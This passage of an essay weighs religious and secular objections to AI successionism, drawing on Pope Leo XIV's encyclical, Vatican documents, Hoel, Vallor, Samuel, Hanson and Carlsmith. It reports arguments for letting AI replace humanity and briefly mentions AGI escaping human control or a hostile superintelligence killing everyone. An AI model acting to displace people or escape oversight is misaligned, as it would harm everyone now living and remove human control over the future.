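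Verdon would have to give a reason to value the capture of energy, or the consciousness that he hopes will come with it. His best arguments in the interview with Fridman are that a few companies and a government could form an AI cartel, which he fears, and that people who deploy harmful systems should be liable for the damage. Aguirre also wants liability, but in a stricter form and with regulation that Verdon would strongly oppose. Neither of Verdon's arguments involves thermodynamics or gives anyone a reason to want humanity replaced. Sutton needs to show why a universe of designed minds would be better for anybody in particular, including the people who would have to make room for it.

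Humanists also have to justify their views. Explaining where a preference for human beings came from need not discredit it, but the preference gives the people who hold it no authority over an AI that turns out to have interests. Humanists who also say that no machine could ever be conscious, or that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, are making factual claims, which fear or pride could easily distort. To support them, they need evidence about brains, computers and the behaviour of actual AI systems. Kingsnorth has the most to prove, at least to readers who are not Christians, because he has to persuade them that there is a God whose place the Machine has taken.

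## What do religious critics object to?

Pope Leo XIV objects to successionism without sharing Kingsnorth's suspicion that a spirit is at work in AI. He does so in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a teaching letter addressed to the whole Catholic Church and often to people outside it. He signed it on 15 May 2026, ten days before its release, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers.

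Most of Leo's letter concerns the dangers of AI, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*. He wants people to "disarm" the technology, meaning free it from monopolies and open it to public debate, but he insists that he is not against technical progress. From paragraph 112 he turns to transhumanism and posthumanism, and by paragraph 126 he has concluded that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

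### Whom is the pope arguing with?

Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026), the cardinal who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, links that conclusion to posthumanism, some forms of which "go so far as suggesting that humanity be replaced". But "posthumanism" covers several views, and the Vatican does not always use the word in the same way.

In paragraph 118 Leo quotes *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where Are You Going, Humanity?", 2026) by the International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians who advise the doctrine office. He had approved the study's publication three months before he signed his own letter. The study defines transhumanism in the usual way, with an emphasis on defeating ageing and death. It describes posthumanists "in the strict sense" as going further and denying that any human form is worth preserving. They favour the cyborg, a hybrid of person and machine, and reject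 the transhumanist view that puts human beings at the centre.

Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, gave a simpler definition in an earlier text, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). A footnote describes posthumanists as people who expect technology to change us so much that we may no longer be truly human.

Neither definition fits Daniel Faggella or Richard Sutton very well. Faggella thinks consciousness is worth preserving, but he doesn't think anyone has to become a cyborg to preserve it. An AI that a company built from scratch would be neither an enhanced human nor a hybrid. The theologians come closer to successionism when they mention "dreams even of replacing humanity", and when they worry that AGI could escape human control through a process that some people present as destiny. But when they mention autonomous machines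 that dominate the planet, they are describing fears found in films and novels.

Leo's argument also focuses on transhumanism and posthumanism, so it is mainly about enhancement and hybrids. His conclusion against replacing humanity is broader and also applies to an AI that took humanity's place. A successionist could fairly complain that the pope has condemned successionism without discussing its most important version.

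However, Leo denies that AI has experience or conscience. If he is right, no AI of the kind he describes could be Faggella's worthy successor, because consciousness would end with the last human being. The denial also bears on aligning AI with human values, which Leo criticises a few paragraphs later. On his premises, even a perfectly aligned AI would do what good people do without knowing that it was good. Such an AI might be a safe tool, but few people would want it to take humanity's place.

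### When a better species makes some people seem worse

Leo's most useful argument for readers of any religion or none is about how successionist ideas affect people who are alive now. He warns that if we think of humanity as something "to be perfected or surpassed", we will come to see some lives as less worthy than others.

1. Those who want to surpass humanity say that a more capable being would be more valuable.
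2. If so, value depends on capability.
3. Human beings differ in capability.
4. So some human beings are worth less than others, and the least capable are worth least.

The International Theological Commission makes the same complaint about what it calls elitist perfectionism. It says that people seem to be acceptable only if they become more perfect, so one may wonder whether particular human beings have become "superfluous". It also foresees a division between a superior humanity with the best equipment and a primitive one "doomed for extinction", and asks who would decide which people belonged to which group, and on what basis.

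They add that people built hospitals and schools because everyone falls ill and every child starts out ignorant. If the powerful no longer had these needs, they would have less reason to pay for the hospitals that everybody else still used. Something similar already happens when the rich send their children to private schools and lose interest in public ones, though many rich people still vote for higher school taxes.

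The argument works well against anyone who ranks beings by intelligence, as Sutton seemed to do in his exchange with Samuel. It works less well against Derek Shiller, who wants happier beings to exist but never says that an unhappy person matters less than a happy one.

A successionist could therefore avoid the fourth step by denying the first. Leo might still be right about what would happen in practice, because people do not always keep such distinctions in mind. If a company announced that it would eventually replace its whole staff with better workers, the announcement would not insult any one employee, but the slower ones would be the first to feel unwelcome. The theologians cite no evidence on whether successionism makes anyone treat disabled or elderly people worse, which is a question for psychologists.

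### Do people flourish through their limits?

Leo also claims that people flourish through their limits, not only in spite of them. This goes beyond saying that a frail person is as valuable as a strong one, because it implies that a being without our limits would miss something good.

Fernandez summarises the examples Leo gives near the end of his discussion. They include women who "helped to make history more human", such as Dorothy Day, Mother Teresa and Marie Curie, and martyrs such as Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who volunteered to die in place of another prisoner at Auschwitz. Leo then cites "martyrs of everyday life", including parents, nurses and volunteers.

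These people support his claim better than an abstract defence of weakness would. Kolbe could give his life for a stranger only because he had one life and could lose it. A digital mind with a backup copy could offer to be deleted, but it would be offering much less. Nurses are admirable partly because they get tired and keep going. *Antiqua et Nova* makes the point more gently, saying that people can learn a great deal from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or even a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match such experiences.

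Some limits, such as polio, are bad, and Catholics have founded thousands of hospitals to remove limits of that kind. A successionist could answer Leo by separating a limit from people's response to it. Kolbe's sacrifice was good, but it would have been far better if Auschwitz had never made it necessary. This reply is a reconstruction, but it is close to Shiller's argument that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery.

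The International Theological Commission warns against both resigning ourselves to every limitation and exalting strength while ignoring weakness. It distinguishes the struggle to change unjust conditions from resentment of human nature itself, but gives little help in telling them apart. It says enhancement must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", but people who disagree about enhancement disagree about what is humanly sensible. A drug that let everyone live to 120 in good health, for example, would seem sensible to many Catholics.

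Leo's claim would be more defensible if it concerned only a few very general limits: people depend on one another, cannot do everything, and will die. Friendship would be strange between beings who could never need anything from each other. Time with a dying father matters more because there is little of it. Without such limits, we might be free of many troubles but also have little reason to care about anyone in particular.

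Even if that is true, it does not rule out an artificial successor, because AIs have limits too. They run on hardware that breaks and electricity that someone has to supply. They could depend on one another, and engineers could make them mortal by forbidding backups. The argument from limits would then favour some AI designs over others. To show that no design would be an acceptable successor, Leo needs to identify some other difference between people and machines.

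### The image of God

The difference he and his advisers rely on comes from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. Theologians have long disagreed about what the image consists of. Augustine located it in reason, which sets people above other animals, and *Antiqua et Nova* quotes him on this in a note.

If God's image in us is our reason, a machine that reasons as well as we do would seem to bear that image too. The dicasteries answer that AI does not reason in the relevant sense. They follow Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished *ratio*, working things out step by step, from *intellectus*, grasping directly that something is true. In their view, AI can at most imitate the first. They also argue that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, a history, and relationships with others and with God, whereas a machine's "intelligence" is only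 a label for the tasks it performs.

It is unclear what could count against this answer. The dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that a later system might. But they say in a footnote that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". If that is a prediction, they need evidence about future machines. If it is a definition, no behaviour would change their minds, and a successionist who thinks that some machine is conscious cannot argue the point with them.

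Religious critics' better argument does not depend on what machines can do. They write that a person's worth comes from God, who made each person in his image, and not from skills or achievements. It therefore remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old man who is suffering. If ability does not give people this worth, an AI cannot acquire it by becoming more able, and so cannot outrank the unconscious patient.

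This argument is consistent, and it answers Faggella more directly than the argument from limits does. His definition of a worthy successor starts from what a being can do, and on the Catholic view no ability would give an AI a better claim to the future than a newborn baby has. But the argument's central claim depends on revelation. A secular reader can agree that an unconscious patient matters but attribute this to something else, perhaps the patient's past, chance of recovery or family's love. Some of these explanations would also apply to an AI.

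Catholics also believe that every person has an immortal soul. The International Theological Commission describes the soul as what organises matter into a living body and gives people a transcendence that transhumanism "can neither achieve nor surpass". On this view, engineers who copied every function of the brain would still not have made a person, because the soul is not part of the brain. The engineers might reply that nobody can tell by looking which beings have a soul.

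Alan Turing considered a similar objection in his 1950 paper introducing the Turing test, which the dicasteries cite. He suggested that denying God could give a machine a soul places a serious restriction on God's power. Engineers who built such a machine, he argued, would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children, since both would provide a home for a soul that God made. Turing said he was not very impressed with theological arguments, but this one is awkward for believers, who have to explain how they know that God would not give a machine a soul. They could answer that God has told people about human souls but not about mechanical ones. That is a reason to doubt that machines would have souls, and not to stake humanity's future on it, but it doesn't prove that they wouldn't.

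### Becoming more than human

Christians also hope to become more than they are, which complicates the Church's dispute with transhumanists. The International Theological Commission approvingly quotes a verb that Dante invented in the first canto of his *Paradiso*, *trasumanar*, which means to pass beyond the human. The commission says that the desire to surpass oneself is part of human nature, and that its true object is "divinisation", a share in God's life.

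These critics therefore need to explain why one way of surpassing the human is good and another bad. Their test is whether it involves "the replacement or suppression of the human". In divinisation, as they understand it, the same person survives and becomes more fully herself. They believe God gives this as a gift, whereas transhumanists hope to produce something like it by technical means. Christians also expect the resurrection of the body, so they do not hope to live in heaven as disembodied minds.

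For this reason the theologians compare transhumanism with Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers wanted to free the spirit from matter. Pope Francis had used the word for modern attempts at salvation that leave the body and the community behind. The comparison fits Sam Altman, who wants to upload his brain, but not Peter Thiel, who would rather keep his body, or Shiller, whose artificial beings never had bodies to escape. *Antiqua et Nova* also overgeneralizes when it claims that both transhumanists and posthumanists regard the body more as an obstacle than as part of the person.

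Someone who doesn't believe in God can still use the test of survival. It gives a person a reason to prefer a treatment that heals their mind to a program that replaces it, and it counts against any future in which no human beings remain. But it is less useful for explaining why survival in a human form is better than having happier successors. The theologians can say that God intends each human being for eternal life, so no successor could make up for the loss of even one. A secular critic would have to show on other grounds that people are irreplaceable.

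The contrast between gift and technique is also less sharp than it looks. Catholics thank God for antibiotics, and *Antiqua et Nova* describes scientific achievements as ultimately gifts from God. The theologians have not excluded the possibility that a believer could regard a longer life in the same way. Some Christians call themselves transhumanists. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response to Leo in a Christian transhumanist newsletter, praises the encyclical's "pastoral approach" and takes from it the question of what the new technologies will do to uplift "the least among us". That concern is compatible with a good deal of enhancement, provided poor people also have access to it.

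### Idols and stewards

A successionist might ask why people who already trust God with their future could not trust a kind superintelligence with it, since God is also far wiser than they are and they do not expect to overrule him.

The dicasteries would call this idolatry, the worship of something people have made as though it were God. They think AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak, or at least appear to. But it is still a product of human minds, trained on human writing and kept going by human labour. So people who worship it are really worshipping humanity, and they become slaves to their own work.

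The full charge of idolatry has force only for people who believe in God, but part of it applies even without that belief. If a few companies build the machine that everyone obeys, obeying it may mean obeying those companies, and *Antiqua et Nova* warns about how few of them there are. This secular version applies only while the companies control the machine. If Anthony Aguirre is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, people who submitted to one would be submitting to something that humans had made but no longer controlled.

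The Church also objects to people being managed, even benevolently. The International Theological Commission quotes Pope Paul VI, who wrote that people are truly human only if they are masters of their own actions and "architects of their own progress". This is very close to Ruxandra Teslo's complaint about a benevolent machine that leaves people with nothing important to decide, and it does not depend on revelation. Believers can reconcile it with obedience to God because, in the theologians' account, God waits for a free answer and does not run people's lives for them. A superintelligence could in principle be just as restrained, but only if its builders wanted it to be.

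*Will AI Be Alive?*, published in The New Atlantis, is a more unusual religious response. It introduces a three-part essay that follows the Belgian cardinal Joseph Cardijn's method of seeing, judging and then acting. The essay begins with a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that AGI was only a few years away and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. It refers to technologists who want to build "a successor species to the human race", so it targets successionists more directly than the Vatican's texts do.

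The New Atlantis essay also differs from the Vatican on what such machines would be. Drawing on Aristotle, it concludes that they would be "in a partial but real sense, an artificial form of life", because they would act on their own and perhaps even follow their own laws. On this view, people should be stewards of these beings rather than their masters or slaves.

The third part, The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, raises the worry about worship. It notes that a husband in the Anglican wedding service tells his wife that he worships her with his body, and it concludes that people who "marry" holograms or bond with chatbots have begun to worship them too. It also quotes the novelist David Foster Wallace, who said that everybody worships something and that almost anything other than a god or a firm set of principles "will eat you alive". Wallace meant this for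 believers and unbelievers alike, but it is true only if worship includes whatever a person cares about most. A lonely man may depend too much on a chatbot without treating it as divine, and he would need friends more than a better theology.

*Antiqua et Nova* includes the biblical idea of stewardship. In Genesis 2, God puts Adam in a garden to "till" it and "keep" it. A steward looks after someone else's property, so he may improve it but may not give it away. If the Earth belongs to God, people have no right to hand it to an AI, even by a unanimous vote. This would rule out a handover that Aguirre is prepared to accept if it is fully discussed first.

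Faggella could also claim to be a steward, since a faithful steward of the flame who grew old might well look for an abler successor. Religious critics would have to reply that a steward does not choose his own replacement unless the owner tells him to. That reply depends on there being an owner. A secular reader could still think of herself as holding the Earth in trust for future generations, but she would have to decide on other grounds whether those generations must be human.

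Stewards also need some power over what they look after, and Aguirre argues that people would have none over a superintelligence. If he is right, people could be stewards of AI only if they didn't build superintelligence.

### Could building minds be part of creation?

Religious successionists could base an argument of their own on premises from the Vatican. *Antiqua et Nova* begins by describing science and technology as work that people do together with God to perfect the world he made. It says that human creativity comes from God and glorifies him when people use it well, and it ends by calling technological progress "part of God's plan for creation". Religious successionists could argue that if making a better plough is a way of working with God, making a new mind might be a much greater one, and that parents already do something like it.

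The dicasteries would answer that people must use their abilities for the purpose God gave them, and that technology should serve the human person, which a machine that replaced people would not do. This rules out Faggella's handover, but not making artificial minds that lived alongside people and did them good. A Catholic who thought such minds possible could welcome them as fellow creatures, much as Franciscans speak of brother sun and sister moon, without thinking they should inherit the Earth. So the appeal to shared creation, even if it succeeds, supports only coexistence between people and artificial minds.

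The Vatican has shown little interest in this possibility. The dicasteries devote one clause to people who would "welcome" an AI that might eclipse humanity. They say the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but regard the misuse of AI by malicious people as the more immediate concern. A year later, the International Theological Commission called AGI a goal that was "still far off", although companies were pursuing it with great determination. The Commission also complained that dreams of a posthuman future are a mass distraction from war and poverty.

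### What can the Church ask of unbelievers?

Much of the religious case depends on the image of God, the immortal soul and divine ownership of the Earth, all of which atheists can reject. *Antiqua et Nova* says it is meant for a broader audience than Catholics, and to reach that audience it has to rely on reasons that other people could share. The introduction in The New Atlantis describes how early modern philosophers and lawyers did this by arguing *etsi deus non daretur*, as if God were not a given, so that their conclusions would hold for everybody.

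Some of the religious critics' arguments pass that test. The worry about less worthy lives requires only the belief that people's worth does not depend on their abilities. Paul VI's point about people being the architects of their own progress requires no doctrine. The theologians also cite a rule of the philosopher Hans Jonas, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". Jonas published it in 1979 as a principle of ethics for a technological age, and he did not ask readers to believe in God. The rule forbids replacing humanity outright. But a successionist can ask why human life must be permanent, and the Church has a fuller answer than Jonas does for people who can accept it.

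Successionists would be right that religious doctrine does not bind unbelievers, but the same principle applies to their own beliefs. Very few people believe that the universe is meant to become more intelligent, or that humanity exists to carry a flame, and a company that acted on those beliefs would impose them on everyone else. If the world's Catholics, who number about 1.4 billion, stopped the construction of a successor, Sutton would lose something he had hoped to see, whereas his wish in its strongest form would cost them the world in which they raise their children and bury their dead.

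## Must human nature stay as it is?

Pope Leo XIV's argument that people flourish through their limits counts against enhancing people as well as replacing them. Sigal Samuel and Shannon Vallor also reject AI succession, but they would let people change themselves, perhaps a good deal. The critics therefore disagree about whether rejecting AI succession requires rejecting human enhancement too.

Opposing AI successionism doesn't logically require wanting human nature to stay as it is. A person can object to losing a job to a robot and still want a better memory. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* claims that the people who wrote a bestselling book against building superintelligence don't care whether our species dies out. The charge is severe, but it would make no sense if everyone who wanted to stop AI also wanted to keep people as they are.

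García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) distinguish transhumanists, who they say disregard the body and want exponential enhancement, from people who favour gradual enhancement within our current limits. If this distinction holds, a humanist can welcome enhancement while rejecting transhumanism, but bioconservatives doubt that it would hold for long.

### Where would improvement end?

Charles Rubin, who has criticised transhumanists and radical environmentalists since the 1990s, makes the bioconservative case in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023). He reviews a book by the literary critic Adam Kirsch about people who look forward to a world without humans. Rubin expected a humanist like Kirsch to oppose them, but Kirsch writes that setting "an arbitrary limit to progress" is reactionary and incompatible with the freedom and reason that humanists honour.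 He ends by hoping that we aren't unlucky enough to be born into the last generation.

Rubin blames this surrender on Kirsch's kind of humanism. A reconstruction of the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology will offer a long series of improvements, and some people will want each of them.
2. A humanist who thinks every limit on progress is arbitrary has no ground for refusing any of them.
3. After enough improvements, nobody would be human in the ordinary sense.
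4. So this humanist has no ground for refusing the end of humanity.

The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* gives a reason to accept the third step. Transhumanists hope for flourishing far beyond the life we know, but human minds and bodies limit how much we can flourish.

The second step is weaker, because an arbitrary limit can still be worth having. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is useful even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed. The Philosopher points out that people vary so much that it is hard to define enhancement as moving someone beyond the human norm, for example from an IQ of 100 to one of 170. No particular score turns a clever human into a posthuman, but people can make sound judgments without an exact boundary, as drivers do when they switch on their headlights at dusk.

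The argument works better against people who measure each improvement from the level already reached. Suppose a society lets each generation raise some ability by 2 per cent over its parents' level. Hardly anyone would be alarmed, but the ability would double in 35 generations and be about a thousand times greater after 350, or roughly 9,000 years. If the law instead capped everyone at 2 per cent above the people of 2026, the change would stop there. Enhancement "within our current limits" is a real restriction only if "current" always refers to the same date. This is the best reason for a fixed human standard, even if the choice of date is arbitrary.

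Rubin's own reason for keeping humanity is that people can bear to work for a future they will not live to see because their descendants will benefit. He asks why anyone should maintain institutions or have children if everything is leading to a world without descendants, or to superintelligences that no human could understand. This is a good objection to extinction but a poor one to enhancement, since people might work even harder for grandchildren who would live to 150 in good health.

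Rubin also defends Leon Kass, a bioethicist who wrote in 1997 of the "wisdom of repugnance" at human cloning. Kirsch objects that people once felt repugnance at homosexuality and interracial marriage. Rubin answers that Kass treats the feeling as a reason to start thinking, not as a substitute for thought. That defence is fair, but it means the standard for judging an enhancement has to come from reasoning, and people who think about an enhancement may decide their disgust was mistaken.

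Some philosophers would judge changes to human nature by what people can do and be. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2023) takes its notion of human essence from Martha Nussbaum, who strongly opposes Kass's reliance on emotion. Her theory of justice lists capabilities that everyone should have, such as living in good health, forming attachments and playing. *The Plasticities of Human Nature* similarly defines our nature as the sum of typical human properties, structures and capabilities, and accepts that it can evolve. Such a standard would allow a vaccine against dementia and forbid an edit that left people unable to love. But an AI might one day form attachments and play, so a list of capabilities does not explain why the beings who have them should be human.

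### The Shakespeare test

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed a more vivid criterion in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He wrote the essay a week after Google introduced PaLM and OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, so it dates from April 2022, before most of the critics in this dispute had published. In his "Shakespeare Test", we ask whether aspects of Shakespeare's work would still be visible in a future civilisation and whether its members could still appreciate the plays. If love, ambition and the quarrels of parents and children meant nothing to them, Hoel thinks we could not judge whether their world was good. Murder, for example, would hardly matter to a mind that could copy itself endlessly.

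Hoel applies the test to whole civilisations, so imagine one made up entirely of gene-edited humans. He would let doctors repair genetic diseases, and he thinks that people who had abolished death might still enjoy Shakespeare, since many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. He is much more worried about designer children, for a reason that comes from evolutionary biology. On the traditional view, a gene for helping others spreads if

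*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the other person, *r* is how closely related the two are, and *c* is the cost to the helper. Hoel prefers a broader version,

*rb* + *B*ₑ > *c*,

where *B*ₑ is the benefit to the group as a whole. Suppose that helping costs 3 and benefits a sister, who shares half the helper's genes, by 4. Then *rb* is only 2, and kinship alone will not spread the gene. If the group also gains 2, the total is 4 and the gene spreads. Hoel expects parents who design a child to ignore *B*ₑ, because their child would pay for the kindness and the neighbours would enjoy it. They would choose intelligence over empathy, and their children would grow up like the Greek gods, gorgeous and cruel. He thinks these people would dismiss Shakespeare as just another Neanderthal.

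Biologists disagree about how much selection between groups matters, as Hoel acknowledges. One of his readers also doubts that these people would feel contempt, presuming that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, don't call everyone else subhuman. But even if Hoel is right about their characters, they would probably pass his test, because it can identify people who have become strange but not those who have become wicked. Arrogant and competitive people would recognise themselves in the history plays. Richard III, whom Hoel quotes in the same essay, smiles while he murders.

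An uploaded mind is harder to assess. A woman who had loved *Hamlet* would presumably still quote it after uploading, but Hoel doubts that she would necessarily feel anything, and an unconscious upload could not appreciate the play. He relies partly on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following rulebooks, without understanding the language. In a 2020 survey that Hoel cites, fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers thought that the room understands Chinese. He also cites integrated information theory, which he helped to develop. According to this theory, a computer that simulated a brain perfectly might still be unconscious because it would not combine information in the right way.

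Talking to the woman would therefore not settle whether she had passed. If she were conscious, the result might depend on how people used the technology. *Romeo and Juliet* would puzzle a society in which everyone kept a backup, but uploads who refused to make copies could still lose one another.

A separate AI that had never been a person might pass the outward part of the test more easily than most people, because its developers can train it on every play and centuries of criticism. Hoel would fail an AI that had no conscious experience. But if the AI were conscious and *King Lear* really moved it, it would pass without a human body or human ancestors, and Daniel Faggella could adopt the test as part of his definition of a worthy successor.

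Hoel's test distinguishes familiar minds from alien ones, but he clearly wants to favor humans in particular. He ends the essay by chanting "Humans forever!" and asks for humans with ten fingers and ten toes. To prefer human minds to other familiar ones, he needs something else, such as Bernard Williams's loyalty to one's own kind.

### A humanism without a blueprint

Vallor would not look for a fixed criterion. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she tells Samuel that there has never been a blueprint for the human that technology could take us away from, and that people have been changing themselves with language, tools and buildings since they climbed down from the trees. She borrows the term "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. She says that, as far as anyone knows, only humans have to decide each morning whether to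 live differently or keep the promises they have made.

Samuel had raised the subject by complaining about humanists who would use technology to treat disease but not to augment the species. She said that everyone is already transhuman "in some sense", because people have long altered themselves through means such as meditation, eyeglasses and antidepressants.

A bioconservative can agree that people have always changed themselves and still object to changes they could not undo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, philosophers who debate enhancement usually mean biological changes to the body and brain. A man can take off his glasses, but if his parents edited his genes when he was an embryo, he may pass the change to his grandchildren.

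Vallor's account of people as the creatures who remake themselves does not support successionism, because self-making has to continue. It might seem to, since becoming machines, or building machines to come after them, could look like the most human thing such creatures ever did. But people who engineered their children to be permanently content with whatever they had would have used their own freedom to end their children's. Vallor also says that human value is bound up with the value of other living things, and that for a threatened being "survival is a positive future". If people gave way to a successor, they would neither survive nor continue to remake themselves.

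Her view is less useful to a parliament that has to decide which enhancements to license. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (Lee, 2025) praises her book for asking what people might become if they let machines that extrapolate from old data shape their sense of what is possible, but finds that her recommendations sometimes lack concrete detail about institutions and design. She told Samuel that her humanism allows for sharing the planet with many more kinds of mind, and that she resents technology companies for selling imitations of them.

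Samuel gives more definite guidance. Her Vox article on successionists, published eleven days after the interview, criticises Leo's new encyclical and proposes four revisions to humanism:

- It should not give humanity a cosmic goal.
- It should not try to perfect people.
- It should not rank species.
- It should not claim to see things from the point of view of the universe.

Pope Leo could accept Samuel's ban on perfecting people, but he could not accept the other revisions without giving up his belief that God made human beings for a purpose and in his own image. Samuel's revisions therefore remove much of the pope's case against succession, as well as Faggella's flame and Richard Sutton's "best universe". They leave only people's attachment to one another and to their own lives.

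None of this forbids enhancement, since someone can want a stronger heart without believing in a perfect one. But Samuel thinks people should be protected from implicit coercion, the pressure to enhance yourself because everyone else has. If most surgeons took a drug that let them operate for twenty hours, a surgeon who refused it might never find work, even though no law required her to take it. Samuel also wants people to choose enhancements democratically and proceed in small steps.

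These conditions can conflict. If a majority voted to allow the drug, the surgeon would face more pressure. Small steps give people time to notice a mistake, but they are also what worries the bioconservative, because enough of them add up to one large change. Samuel could reply that there is nothing to regret if every generation freely chooses its own step. But if she would accept very different descendants on those terms, a successionist can ask why they have to be biological.

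### If our descendants will be strange anyway

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, attributes hostility to AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values we would dislike, with or without AI. He sees two main remaining differences: AI might change faster, and AIs come from "metal and math" rather than sex and parenting. He doubts that their origin can matter so much.

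His question gets harder over longer periods. The Conversation's *Cyborgs v holdout humans* puts the lifespan of a typical mammal species at about a million years and the age of ours at roughly 300,000. Even without gene editing, people in the distant future might differ from us more than we differ from *Homo erectus*.

Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to Hanson that biology keeps human values within bounds. Hanson replied that anthropologists have found human values to be extremely varied. Grace's suggestion is still plausible, since every known culture consists of people who were once helpless infants and will die. But it supports bioconservatives better than it supports Samuel, because biology can limit human values only as long as people don't alter it.

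In the same conversation, Hanson described a difficulty that Hoel also faces. Someone who loves a particular song might not mind losing it if people still listened to hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still had music, or losing music if they still had something skilful and expressive to enjoy. Hanson said he could find no principle for deciding where to stop. A person could choose Shakespeare, but could as easily choose the English language or the capacity to tell stories.

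Hanson also makes a positive argument for welcoming AIs in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Because developers are now giving AIs our art, humour, law and friendship, he calls AIs "literally our descendants". He compares opposing them to keeping everyone on Earth in case the people who settled space became richer and more powerful. Before anyone has left, he says, no rival space people exist, only our own possible descendants.

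The argument relies too heavily on the word "descendants." Econlib (2016) had already objected that almost everyone uses it for biological humans. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers that he means it in the technical Darwinian sense, in which a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes. He accepts that a novel is then its author's descendant, and that a pebble you kick has descendants among the pebbles it hits. But people love their grandchildren without loving everything they cause. A reader replied that broadening the word to cover both cases does not show that we should broaden our concern as well.

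Hanson says the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those who inherit more of our features, need our support, seem likely to spread, and "least hurt other descendants". An AI that displaced our grandchildren would do very badly on the last criterion.

In reply to Hanson, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that AIs will murder people from the fear that they will have worthless values. He says that if human values would also drift until the future was worthless to us, we would have a reason to exert more control over the human future, not to worry less about AI. He admits that such control makes him uncomfortable.

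Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, is glad of whatever process gave it its values. A better question is whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but someone might have persuaded him that he was wrong. Hanson denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith says that if Hanson is right, we should expect future values to horrify us even after full reflection, which is hardly a reason to welcome them.

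### Consent, survival and continuity

Even if Carlsmith is right that drift is no reason to welcome AI, humanists still have to explain why AI succession would be worse than gradual human change. One answer is that people have not consented to AI succession. Neither a baby nor an AI can consent to being created, so the relevant consent is everyone else's. Having a child does not deprive other people of control over their lives, but building a superintelligence might.

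Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and he credits progress partly to their ignorance. If so, requiring consent to every change would have prevented much of that progress. Humanists could require consent only for irreversible changes, which would still cover an uncontrollable superintelligence. But this rule would permit a handover to AI that everyone wanted. It would also permit a million years of small changes, each approved by the people alive at the time.

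Consent raises a further problem for humanists who accept enhancement. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks why our descendants should not choose what they become, as we do. That is a reason to be wary of anyone who designs them. Parents have little control over what their children end up wanting, while a company can retrain an AI until it wants what the company wants. But parents who chose their daughter's temperament would have some of the same power, so humanists who object to AI companies having it should also worry about fertility clinics offering it to parents.

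A clearer difference is that gradual change need not kill anyone now living, whereas a hostile superintelligence might kill everybody. Hanson warns that human descendants may not be safe either. He hopes they would let older people retire and live off their investments, but calls this "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. The objection therefore applies to violent successors of any kind, including enhanced humans, but not to an AI that let everyone live out their lives and inherited the Earth when the last of them died.

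It also doesn't apply to a future that Spinney (2026) describes in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* A guest at a dinner for AI workers in Silicon Valley said the host told them they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because people could upload their minds instead. If everyone took the host's advice and the uploads worked, nobody would have to die early, but there would be no more human babies.

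The remaining disagreement is about continuity. Nina Panickssery cares about our actual descendants, and in a million years of births every child would have human parents, however strange the last child would look to us. Hanson can say that AIs are continuous with us too, through culture. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) helps explain why neither side can settle this by pointing to the facts. The paper concerns AI systems that developers copy or modify. It argues that a later version may keep much of an earlier one's structure, but that this doesn't determine whether they count as the same entity, so someone has to adopt a rule. If the chosen way of describing descendants gives two of them the same description, every rule based on that description must treat them alike.

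The same reasoning applies to humanity. If we describe it only by its language, memories and values, an AI that had inherited all of these could rank equally with our great-grandchildren, but not if we also include birth. Humanists may include birth because it matters to them, though they cannot claim to have discovered that theirs is the only correct description.

Critics of AI successionism might instead object that AI would arrive too suddenly. Hanson asks in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* why he should care about clock time. One reason is that generations need to overlap. A grandmother can teach her grandson, argue with him and sometimes learn from him, which is much of what makes the future feel like hers. But Hanson's fiftyfold acceleration would fit a thousand years of change into twenty, so she might have no more in common with her grandson than with a machine. The objection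 to speed therefore applies to some human futures too.

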